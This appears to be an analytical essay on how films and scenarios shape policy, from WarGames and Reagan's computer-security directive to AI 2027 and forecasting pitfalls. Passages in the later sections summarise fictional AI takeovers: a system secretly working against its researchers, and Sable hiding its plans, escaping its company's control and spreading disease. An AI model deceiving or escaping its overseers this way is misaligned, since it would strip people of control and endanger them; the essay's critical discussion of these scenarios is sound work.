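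Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, gives the fullest account of what followed. That Wednesday, Reagan met cabinet members, military chiefs and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot at length while some of the legislators tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

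Vessey could answer so quickly because his staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham had once worked for the NSA and knew how easily outsiders could get into military computers. Memos, working groups and studies followed, and Latham drafted a presidential directive, NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on September 17, 1984. The directive put the NSA in charge of protecting the government's computers and gave it a role in protecting private ones. According to Kaplan, this was the first time a president or a White House directive had dealt with what people now call cyber warfare.

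Kaplan's book came out in 2016, more than 30 years after these events, but an eyewitness supports the first part of the story. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, watched the film with the Reagans and told MEL Magazine that the president later brought it up with members of Congress. Weinberg recalls that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether it could really happen. So the film very probably prompted Reagan's question to the general. In Harms's version, Reagan "ordered a full national security review", which sounds more deliberate than asking about a film he had just seen.

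It is much less certain that the question led to the directive, because people inside the government had been working on the problem for years. The best source on this is *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal NSA history that the agency later declassified. Johnson describes how Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, took up the issue in the mid-1960s and urged the NSA to get involved. In 1972 a team tested a system that the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to use for secret files. One tester seized control of the whole system from a distant terminal, more or less as Broderick's character does. The Pentagon opened a Computer Security Center on January 1, 1981, two and a half years before Reagan saw the film.

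Johnson's account of NSDD-145 doesn't mention *WarGames*. Johnson attributes the directive to a group of National Security Council staff under Kenneth deGraffenreid, who were worried about Soviet eavesdropping on American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy and possible break-ins to government computers. Officials had also been fighting since the Carter administration over who should control policy on secure communications. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications* describes a related directive from November 1983, which dealt with foreign spies listening in on senior officials in Washington rather than with teenage hackers.

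Johnson's account isn't fully reliable either. Johnson lists the exposure of John Walker's spy ring as one cause of the directive, but Walker's arrest came in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed it. And as an NSA historian working mainly from the agency's files and interviews with its staff, Johnson might easily have missed a remark in a White House meeting. Johnson's omission of the film therefore weakens Kaplan's account without refuting it.

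Without *WarGames*, Reagan would probably still have signed a directive on secure communications at around that time. The film's most likely contribution was to the part about computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the text of NSDD-145, covers computers and telecommunications together on the grounds that the distinction between them was disappearing. Latham already believed this and wanted the NSA to be responsible for securing both. His draft also made him chairman of the committee that would oversee the policy. A question from the president gave him an excellent opportunity to push for this policy. The film plausibly made the directive broader or brought it forward, but nobody has shown by how much.

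The directive didn't last long in its original form. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving the NSA, a spy agency, power over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that limited the agency to classified and national security systems. Warner (2015), in *Notes on the Evolution of Computer Security Policy in the US Government*, concludes that the government may have missed an opportunity in the 1980s. According to Kaplan, when intruders broke into government systems a dozen years later, senior Clinton administration officials were shocked by a danger they thought was new.

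*WarGames* may have had a more lasting effect on Congress. Bankston told MEL Magazine that committees showed clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and that someone there described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws passed in 1984 as part of a larger crime bill and led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking. The evidence is good in that lawmakers used the film openly while they were deciding. But politicians also show clips to support bills they already favor, and teenagers were breaking into real computers at the time, so Congress might have acted without the film.

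The film also owed some of its effect to an expert. While writing it, Lasker and Parkes worried that a military computer would have no connection to public phone lines, so they consulted Ware, who told them that some officers left a connection open to work from home at weekends. The Pentagon had largely ignored Ware's warnings, but one of them reached the president through the film. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames effect". He found that many scientific advisers hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause. The advisers on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998), for example, wanted people to stop laughing at the danger.

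### *The Day After* and nuclear arms control

Four months later, Reagan saw a more disturbing film, ABC's television movie *The Day After*, which depicts a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on November 20, 1983, according to the notes accompanying Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day. The Washington Post's *Washington Today Could Use a Dose of Reagan's Pragmatism* calls this the second-largest audience for a single program until then.

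Reagan had already watched a tape of the film at Camp David on October 10. That day, in another *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed." This is strong evidence of how the film affected him, since he was writing privately about himself within hours of seeing it. But he was describing a feeling rather than a decision. Gizmodo argues that he thought the film vindicated his tough nuclear policy. The diary partly supports this, because Reagan concluded that the country needed a deterrent and had to make sure a nuclear war never happened. A disarmament campaigner could have agreed with the second conclusion while rejecting the first.

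The film was also one of several things that could have frightened Reagan that year. On September 1, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. During the fall he had a detailed briefing on American plans for nuclear war, and his diary page for November 18, two days before the broadcast, lists a briefing by Vessey and the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. American intelligence agencies later reported signs that Soviet leaders had feared an attack that year. The National Security Archive (2013) recounts that Reagan concluded that perhaps the Soviets were "scared of us & think we are a threat", and wanted to discuss it with them face to face. He was also already familiar with the subject of nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, military officers briefed him on the war plans around the time he took office,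 and in November 1981 he flew on the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war.

Admirers of the film connect it with the arms control agreements of Reagan's second term, especially the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. Weinberg flatly denies that any film changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Similarly, according to a Washington Times (2018) opinion piece, *WarGames* reinforced a dislike of nuclear weapons that Reagan already had. As a loyal aide, Weinberg had an obvious reason to present the president as a man of firm convictions, but he is probably right about Reagan's basic opinions. A film may still have made Reagan more eager to act on them.

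Historians have better explanations for the change in policy. Kaplan emphasizes that Reagan realized his own rhetoric and the military's aggressive tactics were making the Russians nervous, and that a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, came to power. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner argues that the administration took office with little interest in arms control and changed course because officials listened to critics of the arms race. If Wittner is right, the film could have influenced policy by strengthening those critics, even if it had little effect on Reagan himself.

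The film would have had to change public opinion for that to happen. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found smaller changes than many people had expected. This isn't very surprising, since most viewers presumably already thought nuclear war would be horrible, and the film didn't take a side on how to prevent one. Viewers who wanted to freeze the number of weapons and viewers who wanted to build more could both have felt that it proved them right.

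The 1987 treaty would very probably have happened without *The Day After*. It came four years after the film, and the Soviet Union had three leaders in that time. The film clearly upset the president, and it may have been one of several things that made him want to talk to the Soviets. Saying more would require linking the film to a specific decision.

### Biden, *Mission: Impossible* and the order on AI

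On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most advanced AI systems to give the government their safety test results. It also told federal agencies to write standards for testing AI and guidance on labeling AI-generated content. The same day, Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had watched it with Biden and told them that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

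Reed was in the room and spoke about it within months, so there is no reason to doubt that Biden saw the film. But Reed didn't claim that it led to the order, and his remark suggests that Biden was already worried. Other people then made stronger claims. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. By 2025 Harms was writing that Biden "reportedly grew concerned about AI after watching" the film, which reverses the sequence in Reed's account.

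Work on the order probably started before Biden saw the film. *Dead Reckoning* opened in American cinemas on July 12, 2023. On July 21, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that the administration was already developing an executive order. Reed didn't say which weekend they watched the film. Unless Camp David got a copy well before the release, Biden had at most nine days to see it and set the work in motion. He had also been discussing AI with his advisers for months.

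In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, Diamond describes an Oval Office meeting in early April at which an aide asked ChatGPT to summarize a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. The result amazed Biden. Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser, has traced the executive order to this demonstration. She said that Biden afterwards asked the team to deal with the risks of AI (Business Insider, 2024). Her account also deserves some suspicion, because it is neat and she was involved, but the demonstration did at least come before the order.

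Boak and O'Brien list many other influences. The president's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. Biden questioned technology executives, campaigners and scientists. He saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. They report that the danger of fake images and sounds led him to prioritize labeling AI-generated material, and that he wanted to protect older people from scammers who could imitate a relative. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Given these other influences, the film's contribution can only have been small, and Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order at much the same time without it.

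The order lasted less than 15 months. Three months after Biden signed it, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported on the work that agencies had completed. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### Atomic bombs, vaccines and a German invasion

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* (1914), before anyone knew how to release the energy in an atom. The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled, in a passage that Harms quotes, that the novel "made a very great impression on me", though he regarded it as fiction and wasn't working in nuclear physics when he read it. In 1933 Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading figure in the field, had dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms. This annoyed Szilard, who remembered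 the book and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. In 1942 he worked with Enrico Fermi on the first artificial chain reaction.

Szilard was a direct witness, though he was speaking long afterwards, and the novel wasn't just an embellishment to a project he already had under way. But it would not have led him to the idea of a chain reaction without Rutherford's remark and his own training as a physicist. Other scientists would also have had the idea without him. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, several groups saw within months that a chain reaction might be possible. Wells probably influenced when Szilard had the idea and how seriously he took its military use, but not whether atomic bombs would ever exist. AI researchers who credit a novel with their choice of career are making a similar claim, and it is just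 as hard to know what they would have done otherwise.

*Contagion* (2011), a film about a deadly pandemic, may have led Britain to order more Covid vaccine. A reader's comment on Harms's essay refers to a 2021 radio interview with Matt Hancock, then the British health secretary, and says the film led him to order 100 million doses rather than 30 million. In the film, vaccine is scarce at first, so the authorities ration it with a lottery of birth dates. Kirby mentions that Ian Lipkin, an expert on infectious diseases, worked on *Contagion* to wake people up, so Hancock, like Reagan, got an expert's warning through a film.

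Britain was going to buy vaccines anyway, so the claim is only that the film affected how many. This makes it more believable than most, because a minister can change a number in a contract after thinking about a film. The main weakness is that the claim comes from Hancock himself, who was describing a purchase that had turned out well at a time when many people were criticizing his handling of the pandemic. Advisers could also have worked out that a country of 67 million people, most of whom would need two doses, would want more than 30 million doses. If Hancock hadn't seen the film, Britain might have placed the same order a little later, though even a short delay could have led to more deaths when countries were competing for vaccines.

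The effect of *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) is harder to judge because so much time passed before anything changed. George Chesney, a British army engineer, wanted Britain to spend more on its defenses. Soon after Germany defeated France, he published this story of a successful German invasion of England. It caused a sensation, but the governing Liberals strongly disliked the idea of spending more. About 20 years later, both main parties supported paying for defenses against an invasion.

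Chesney's story may have helped by making an invasion easy to imagine, and other writers copied it for decades. But in those 20 years Britain also had changes of government, new kinds of warships and several scares about foreign navies, any of which could have changed politicians' minds. With a delay that long, nobody can tell whether the story contributed a lot or nothing. Claims of such delayed influence are also almost impossible to disprove, because supporters of a story that has failed to change policy can always say it needs more time.

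### What the stronger cases have in common

The evidence of influence is strongest for *WarGames*, although the film played a smaller role than its admirers claim. It led Reagan to ask a question, and the answer probably affected a directive. *Contagion* may have changed the size of Britain's vaccine order, if Hancock's account is right. Szilard got an idea from Wells that he used years later. There is good evidence that *The Day After* depressed Reagan, but hardly any that it changed what he did. The timing contradicts the claim about *Mission: Impossible*.

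Reagan and Hancock each had the power to act on what they had seen, and each film raised a question specific enough for someone to answer. An official can look into "Could someone break into our computers?" or "How many doses will we need?" "How do we prevent nuclear war?" is too broad for one official to answer, and Reagan's advisers had been arguing about it for years. The outcome also depended on who got the question. Latham had an answer ready, along with a policy he wanted adopted. If Vessey's staff had sent the question to someone who thought military computers were perfectly safe, the matter could have ended there.

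The officials who saw *Slaughterbots* at the UN in 2017 were also considering a specific question, but many of their governments already wanted to keep the option of building autonomous weapons. The Russian ambassador responded that such weapons were decades away.

These examples probably make fiction look more powerful than it is, since people remember only the successes. The Reagans watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights throughout his presidency, so they must have seen well over a hundred, and only one has a plausible connection to a directive. Another commenter on Harms's essay argues the reverse, that fiction has more influence than we know because important people are embarrassed to admit it. Some surely are, but Reagan described a Matthew Broderick film to a room full of generals and congressmen, and Reed and Hancock both told reporters about what they had watched.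 A film makes a much better anecdote than a briefing paper, so politicians may be more likely to exaggerate a film's influence than to hide it.

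## Why have invented timelines such as AI 2027 spread so far?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how American and Chinese companies might race to build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The scenario appeared on a free website on April 3, 2025, and about a million people visited the site in the first few weeks. On May 21, *The New York Times* published an interview in which Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. By the summer of 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put its readership in the millions.

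Vance's account of his own reading, given within weeks of the scenario's publication, is good evidence of how far *AI 2027* spread. It isn't evidence that the scenario changed anything, because he didn't connect it with any decision. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

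### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he had written a rougher scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he correctly predicted sweeping limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His political predictions were less accurate. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an admission about the 2021 scenario that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

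Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the new scenario with Kokotajlo, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more entertaining. The scenario centers on OpenBrain, an invented American company whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. Each of OpenBrain's AI systems helps to build the next, so progress keeps speeding up. In the fall of 2027, researchers find signs that the latest system is working against them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and a misaligned superintelligence eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to systems it can understand, and the United States makes a deal with China.

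Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote AI 2027 without a particular ending in mind. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end, then scrapped the draft and started over. They wrote the race ending first and added a second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting out the arrival of advanced AI. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, most games end with superintelligence, which is only sometimes obedient, and a few end in a world war. The games start in April 2027, before nearly everything frightening in the scenario happens, because that is the last point in it that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction."

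AI 2027's stated goal is predictive accuracy, but its title is easy to misread. 2027 was the team's modal year, the single most likely one, but they thought the event would probably come later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication and that others on the team expected a longer wait. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go more slowly in about four out of five futures. In November 2025 the team added a note about this to the top of the website, more than seven months after most people had first heard of the scenario.

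### What has happened since

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace forecast in AI 2027. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

Outsiders have checked *AI 2027* too. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although Todd takes the 70–90% figure from the scenario's own authors. *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the magazine found the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity use, data center spending, coding and hacking.

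| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First $500 billion AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| US stock market in 2026 | Up 30% | Not up 30% |
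| Protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington | By the end of 2026 | None |

The forecasts about the technology and the companies selling it have been much more accurate than those about everyone else. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told *MIT Technology Review* that the promised productivity gains haven't arrived. This weakness matters because both endings depend on what governments and the public do.

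Grading a scenario by its pace is also generous, because it assumes that events are following the predicted course, so a forecast that hasn't come true counts as late rather than wrong. The average depends heavily on which measures it includes. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the scenario's authors' own estimate, AI had sped up software research by only 17% of what they had forecast for that point. Benchmark scores and data center construction had pulled the overall figure up to 65%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which matters because customers pay for what AI can do. But revenue doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research, and the whole second half of the scenario depends on that speed-up.

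Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, have moved their forecasts later and then earlier again. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that contributed to the original timelines, says that during 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that codes better than the best engineers slipped to 2029, and Lifland's to about 2032. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030.

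The biggest change came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It defines that arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

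This is a success for a forecast that looked too fast nine months earlier, but it is also a reason for caution about the forecasters' methods. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and they aren't sure why it was wrong. METR's estimate relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of it redacted or based on what staff believed. Such beliefs can be badly wrong. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

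### A memo, a novella, a plan and a parable

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research showed that this sort of story could also frighten investors. Its *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a memo dated June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI agents, and the workers stop spending. Other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI. People and firms then default on their debts, and the losses spread through private lenders to insurers. By the date of the memo, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%.

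Share prices fell in the days after the memo came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip for which a "self-published work of fiction" was partly to blame. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* reports that the memo had 16 million readers on X, and that shares fell by nearly 13% at IBM and 9% at the investment firm KKR. These figures don't separate the memo's effect from that of other news, but the timing does support the claim, which is not true of many claims about the influence of films. A story can also move a market more easily than it can change a law, because traders who don't believe it may still sell if they expect other readers to.

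The trading firm Citadel Securities answered Citrini's memo within days. Its analyst Frank Flight used current economic data to argue against the predicted collapse (Fortune, 2026). The memo was hard to refute because Citrini had called it "a scenario, not a prediction", but Flight could still show that the first steps weren't happening.

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a novel. It follows two invented characters from January 2025 to March 2031, as Europe falls so far behind in AI that it can no longer run its own affairs. The US government rations Europe's access to computing power, while China dominates robotics (Science Business, *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*). The journalist Tom Chivers turned what Juijn and colleagues call a dry scenario into a story, because they wanted readers to feel the danger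 "in your bones". They credit *AI 2027* with introducing the format, but they don't offer their story as a prediction and say the exact dates aren't the point.

Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* (Pearl, 2026) cites a *Guardian* report that members of the European Parliament had read the story and that it had informed unofficial talks between British and German diplomats. This was within about two weeks of publication, so it shows attention rather than a change of policy. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports complaints that the plot ignores AI safety. Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues consider human extinction possible, but they mostly left it out of their story because they think a weak Europe couldn't do anything about it.

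The AI Futures Project used the same format for a proposal in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes what the group thinks *should* happen. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, companies publish all their AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. *AI 2040* presents the deal as a recommendation and its consequences as predictions. This division is honest, but it makes the scenario almost impossible to check, because nobody can test the predictions unless governments adopt the plan.

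*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is an argument with a story in the middle. An invented company, Galvanic, sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it would do better without the company's control, hides its plans and escapes. It then acquires money and human helpers and spreads a disease that causes cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when this will happen or claim that it will happen this way. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, whose moves you can't predict but to whom you can be confident of losing.

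So of the five, only *AI 2027* fully accepts being judged by its dates. Citrini and *Europe 2031* use dates mainly to make a story vivid.

### What a novel lacks

A forecaster who gives precise dates risks looking wrong, and readers respect someone who takes that risk. *Terminator 2* also gives a precise date for Skynet's attack, but nobody thought less of the film when August 29, 1997 passed without one. The dates in a forecast also give journalists a reason to return to the subject, whereas a novel usually gets its reviews in the month it comes out. Each time a date in *AI 2027* approaches, someone can write an article about whether the scenario is coming true. Johannes Haus, a consultant, runs a tracker that splits it into 66 testable claims.

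Dates may have less effect on an individual reader. Menon and Zhang's short texts about AI and jobs were hardly more alarming with an early date than with a distant one.

Footnotes and supplements give experts specific claims to dispute. Someone who doubts *AI 2027* can look up the estimate of computing power behind a particular month and argue with it, which they couldn't do with a novel. AI Futures Project encouraged this by offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. Footnotes can also mislead by making every part of a scenario look equally well researched. *AI 2027* could cite far better data on chips in 2025 than on the behavior of a superintelligence in 2028.

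The reputations of the people behind AI 2027 matter because few readers can judge its forecasts for themselves. They can see that Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and that Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard. A novelist's reputation for telling good stories wouldn't help them decide whether the events could happen. The website also quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, recommending the scenario, and thanks dozens of people who read drafts, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called the scenario "undeniably vivid" and compared parts of it to a thriller. He has also called it a work of fiction rather than science.

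Free access probably helped in a simpler way, by making AI 2027 easy to share. One official can send another a link, and the second can start reading a minute later, without buying anything or revealing an interest in science fiction. AI 2027 also has an audio version and a video.

None of this guarantees readers. The AI Futures Project lists three earlier stories that would have earned its $2,500 prize: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. All three are free online, but far fewer people have heard of them. Alexander's large following, Kokotajlo's public break with OpenAI and growing unease about AI may have helped *AI 2027* spread as much as its format did. Nobody has tested which of these mattered most.

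### Why added detail misleads

A scenario full of causes and dates can seem more likely than a bare claim, even though every added detail makes it less likely. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events, which it can never be.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that professional forecasters make this mistake. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes their experiment with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that same suspension of relations in 1983.

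An invasion and a suspension together are just one way for a suspension to happen, so the combination has to be less likely. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for a suspension from any cause. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Each group saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Readers of a scenario likewise see the detailed version and never have to estimate the plain one.

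A reader who finds every step of a long plot believable can easily conclude that the whole story is probable, even when it isn't. Suppose a scenario has seven steps, and each is 80% likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The first two both happen 64% of the time, the first three 51% of the time, and all seven 0.8⁷, or about 21% of the time, so the full scenario fails about four times out of five. Even if each step were 90% likely, all seven would happen less than half the time.

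The NESS (2026), a skeptics' blog, judges the basic elements of *AI 2027* plausible but the scenario unlikely. Linas makes a similar objection to the Citrini memo, whose scenario requires the economy to change at 10 to 12 times the pace of any precedent and every force that might slow the collapse to fail at once.

The *ending*, however, could have a higher chance than 21%, because other routes could lead to it. If it also occurs in 30% of the futures in which the chain breaks somewhere, its total probability is 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.30, or about 45%. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with their chess comparison, though they think the 30% figure should be far higher. The disagreement is about how likely the other routes are to lead to the same ending, which neither this arithmetic nor a story that follows one route can settle.

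A critic can also abuse the method by splitting any forecast into enough steps to make it look very unlikely. The steps in *AI 2027* aren't independent. If AI takes over most AI research, several later events become much more likely, so a critic who judges each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened will get an overall probability that is too low.

### Is a scenario evidence of anything?

Yudkowsky made a more basic objection to such stories in 2007, long before he published one. In his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people discussing AI kept bringing up *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* as if they were past events to learn from. But a writer chooses a film's events, usually to make a good plot. A story also has to show one outcome, whereas a forecaster should assign probabilities to many.

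Yudkowsky thinks fiction also misleads people who don't take films literally. Someone who says that the future won't be like *The Terminator* may still begin with Skynet and ask how far reality will differ from it. They have given one outcome among thousands extra weight without evidence, and may never consider the others. He concludes that fiction isn't even weak evidence about the future and that people should leave it out when they estimate what will happen.

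Yudkowsky's complaint seems right as a rule about evidence, but it doesn't forbid writing stories. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives its reasons for expecting disaster before the story about Sable, so a reader can skip the story and still judge the argument. A reader can judge *AI 2027* the same way, because its case rests on trends in computing power, coding ability and research speed, which are covered in separate supplements. But most people share the story without the supplements, and for those people the complaint applies in full.

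Pearl, who once wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios, calls such writing "a cheat" because the author starts from an apocalyptic ending and works backwards, including only the steps that lead there. That doesn't match *AI 2027*'s account of how its race ending was written. Working backwards from a chosen ending does fit the hopeful one, which was added to show a better outcome, and *AI 2040*, which openly started from success.

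Pearl is more convincing about readers. He told his readers not to base decisions on what he wrote, and they still told him he had scared them and asked for advice. This is only one author's experience, but Green and Brock's experiments with labels also suggest that telling readers a story is invented makes little difference, and Citrini's disclaimer doesn't seem to have stopped the selling.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) worries more about who benefits from such stories. He criticizes exercises in which AI companies rehearse for "the day after" a catastrophic cyberattack while trying to educate members of Congress. Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, points out that the RAND Corporation ran war games under the same name in the 1990s, including one published in 1996 in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks. He notes that in the war with Iran that began in 2026, cyberattacks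 have been Iran's least effective response. He argues that such stories use fear to win policies that suit whoever tells them, and that news media then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

The charge of self-interest fits AI companies better than it fits Kokotajlo, whose organization, the AI Futures Project, wants those companies to slow down. But the organization depends on donations, and its chief operating officer also helps manage an AI venture fund, so it isn't entirely disinterested. The point about the media applies more widely. The fact that the vice president has read *AI 2027* isn't evidence of whether AI will escape human control, yet it is one of the most repeated facts about the scenario. Lawson doesn't reject planning for disasters. He quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and the AI Futures Project quotes a version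 of the same remark in defense of *AI 2040*.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reply to such criticism mainly by arguing that vague claims are worse. Someone who says AI will "transform society" can never be wrong, whereas AI 2027 gives figures so that people can see years later who was right. Kokotajlo and colleagues also invited critics to state their disagreements publicly. The record so far supports them on this point, because outsiders have been able to show exactly where the scenario failed. But the reply has limits, because getting a company's revenue right in 2026 is some evidence that they understand the industry and very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

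They also argue that writing out the details exposes gaps that a summary hides. AI Futures Project uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for trying to write a detailed, believable story in which a policy you favor works. Someone writing a story in which the United States and China agree to slow down, for example, has to decide how each side would detect a secret data center and what would happen if it found one. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) complains that rival proposals are too abstract for anyone to see their difficulties, and he wants their supporters to write scenarios too.

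Writers discover the gaps in a scenario while drafting it. This is a good reason for policymakers to write scenarios, but a weaker reason for the public to believe them, because a skilled writer can hide the gaps with a confident sentence. Readers benefit mainly if someone who disagrees writes a competing version.

The forecasts may also become harder to check. Most of the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen inside a company, out of public view. *MIT Technology Review* warns that AI companies may stop releasing their best models if those models become more valuable as internal tools than as products, in which case outsiders could no longer tell how closely the world was following the scenario.

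## Who decides whether a film about AI is made and shown?

*AI 2027* could be published online without anyone's permission. A feature film costs millions of dollars before the public sees any of it, so it depends on a series of gatekeepers, the people and firms whose consent a work needs to reach a large audience. Some of these gatekeepers now belong to technology companies with large investments in AI.

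### From script to cinema

A film of a novel usually begins with an option. A producer pays the novelist a modest sum for the exclusive right to buy the film rights within a set period, often a year or 18 months. If the producer finds no backers in that time, the option lapses and the novelist can offer the rights to another producer. An original screenplay skips this stage, but it has no existing readers to reassure investors.

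| Stage | What happens | Who can stop the film |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A producer reserves the film rights to a book | The novelist, or producers who aren't interested |
| Development | Writers revise the script, and the producer looks for a director and stars | Agents, studio executives, the director |
| Finance | A studio or outside investors commit the budget | Whoever controls the money |
| Distribution | A company takes on the job of releasing the film | The distributor's management |
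| Marketing | The distributor picks a date and buys advertising, and cinemas allot screens | The distributor and the cinema chains |

A major studio often develops, finances and distributes a film itself. That helps a film the studio likes, but it also lets one executive overturn approvals that took years to collect. For films about living people, distributors generally also want insurance against defamation claims, and the insurer's lawyers can ask for changes.

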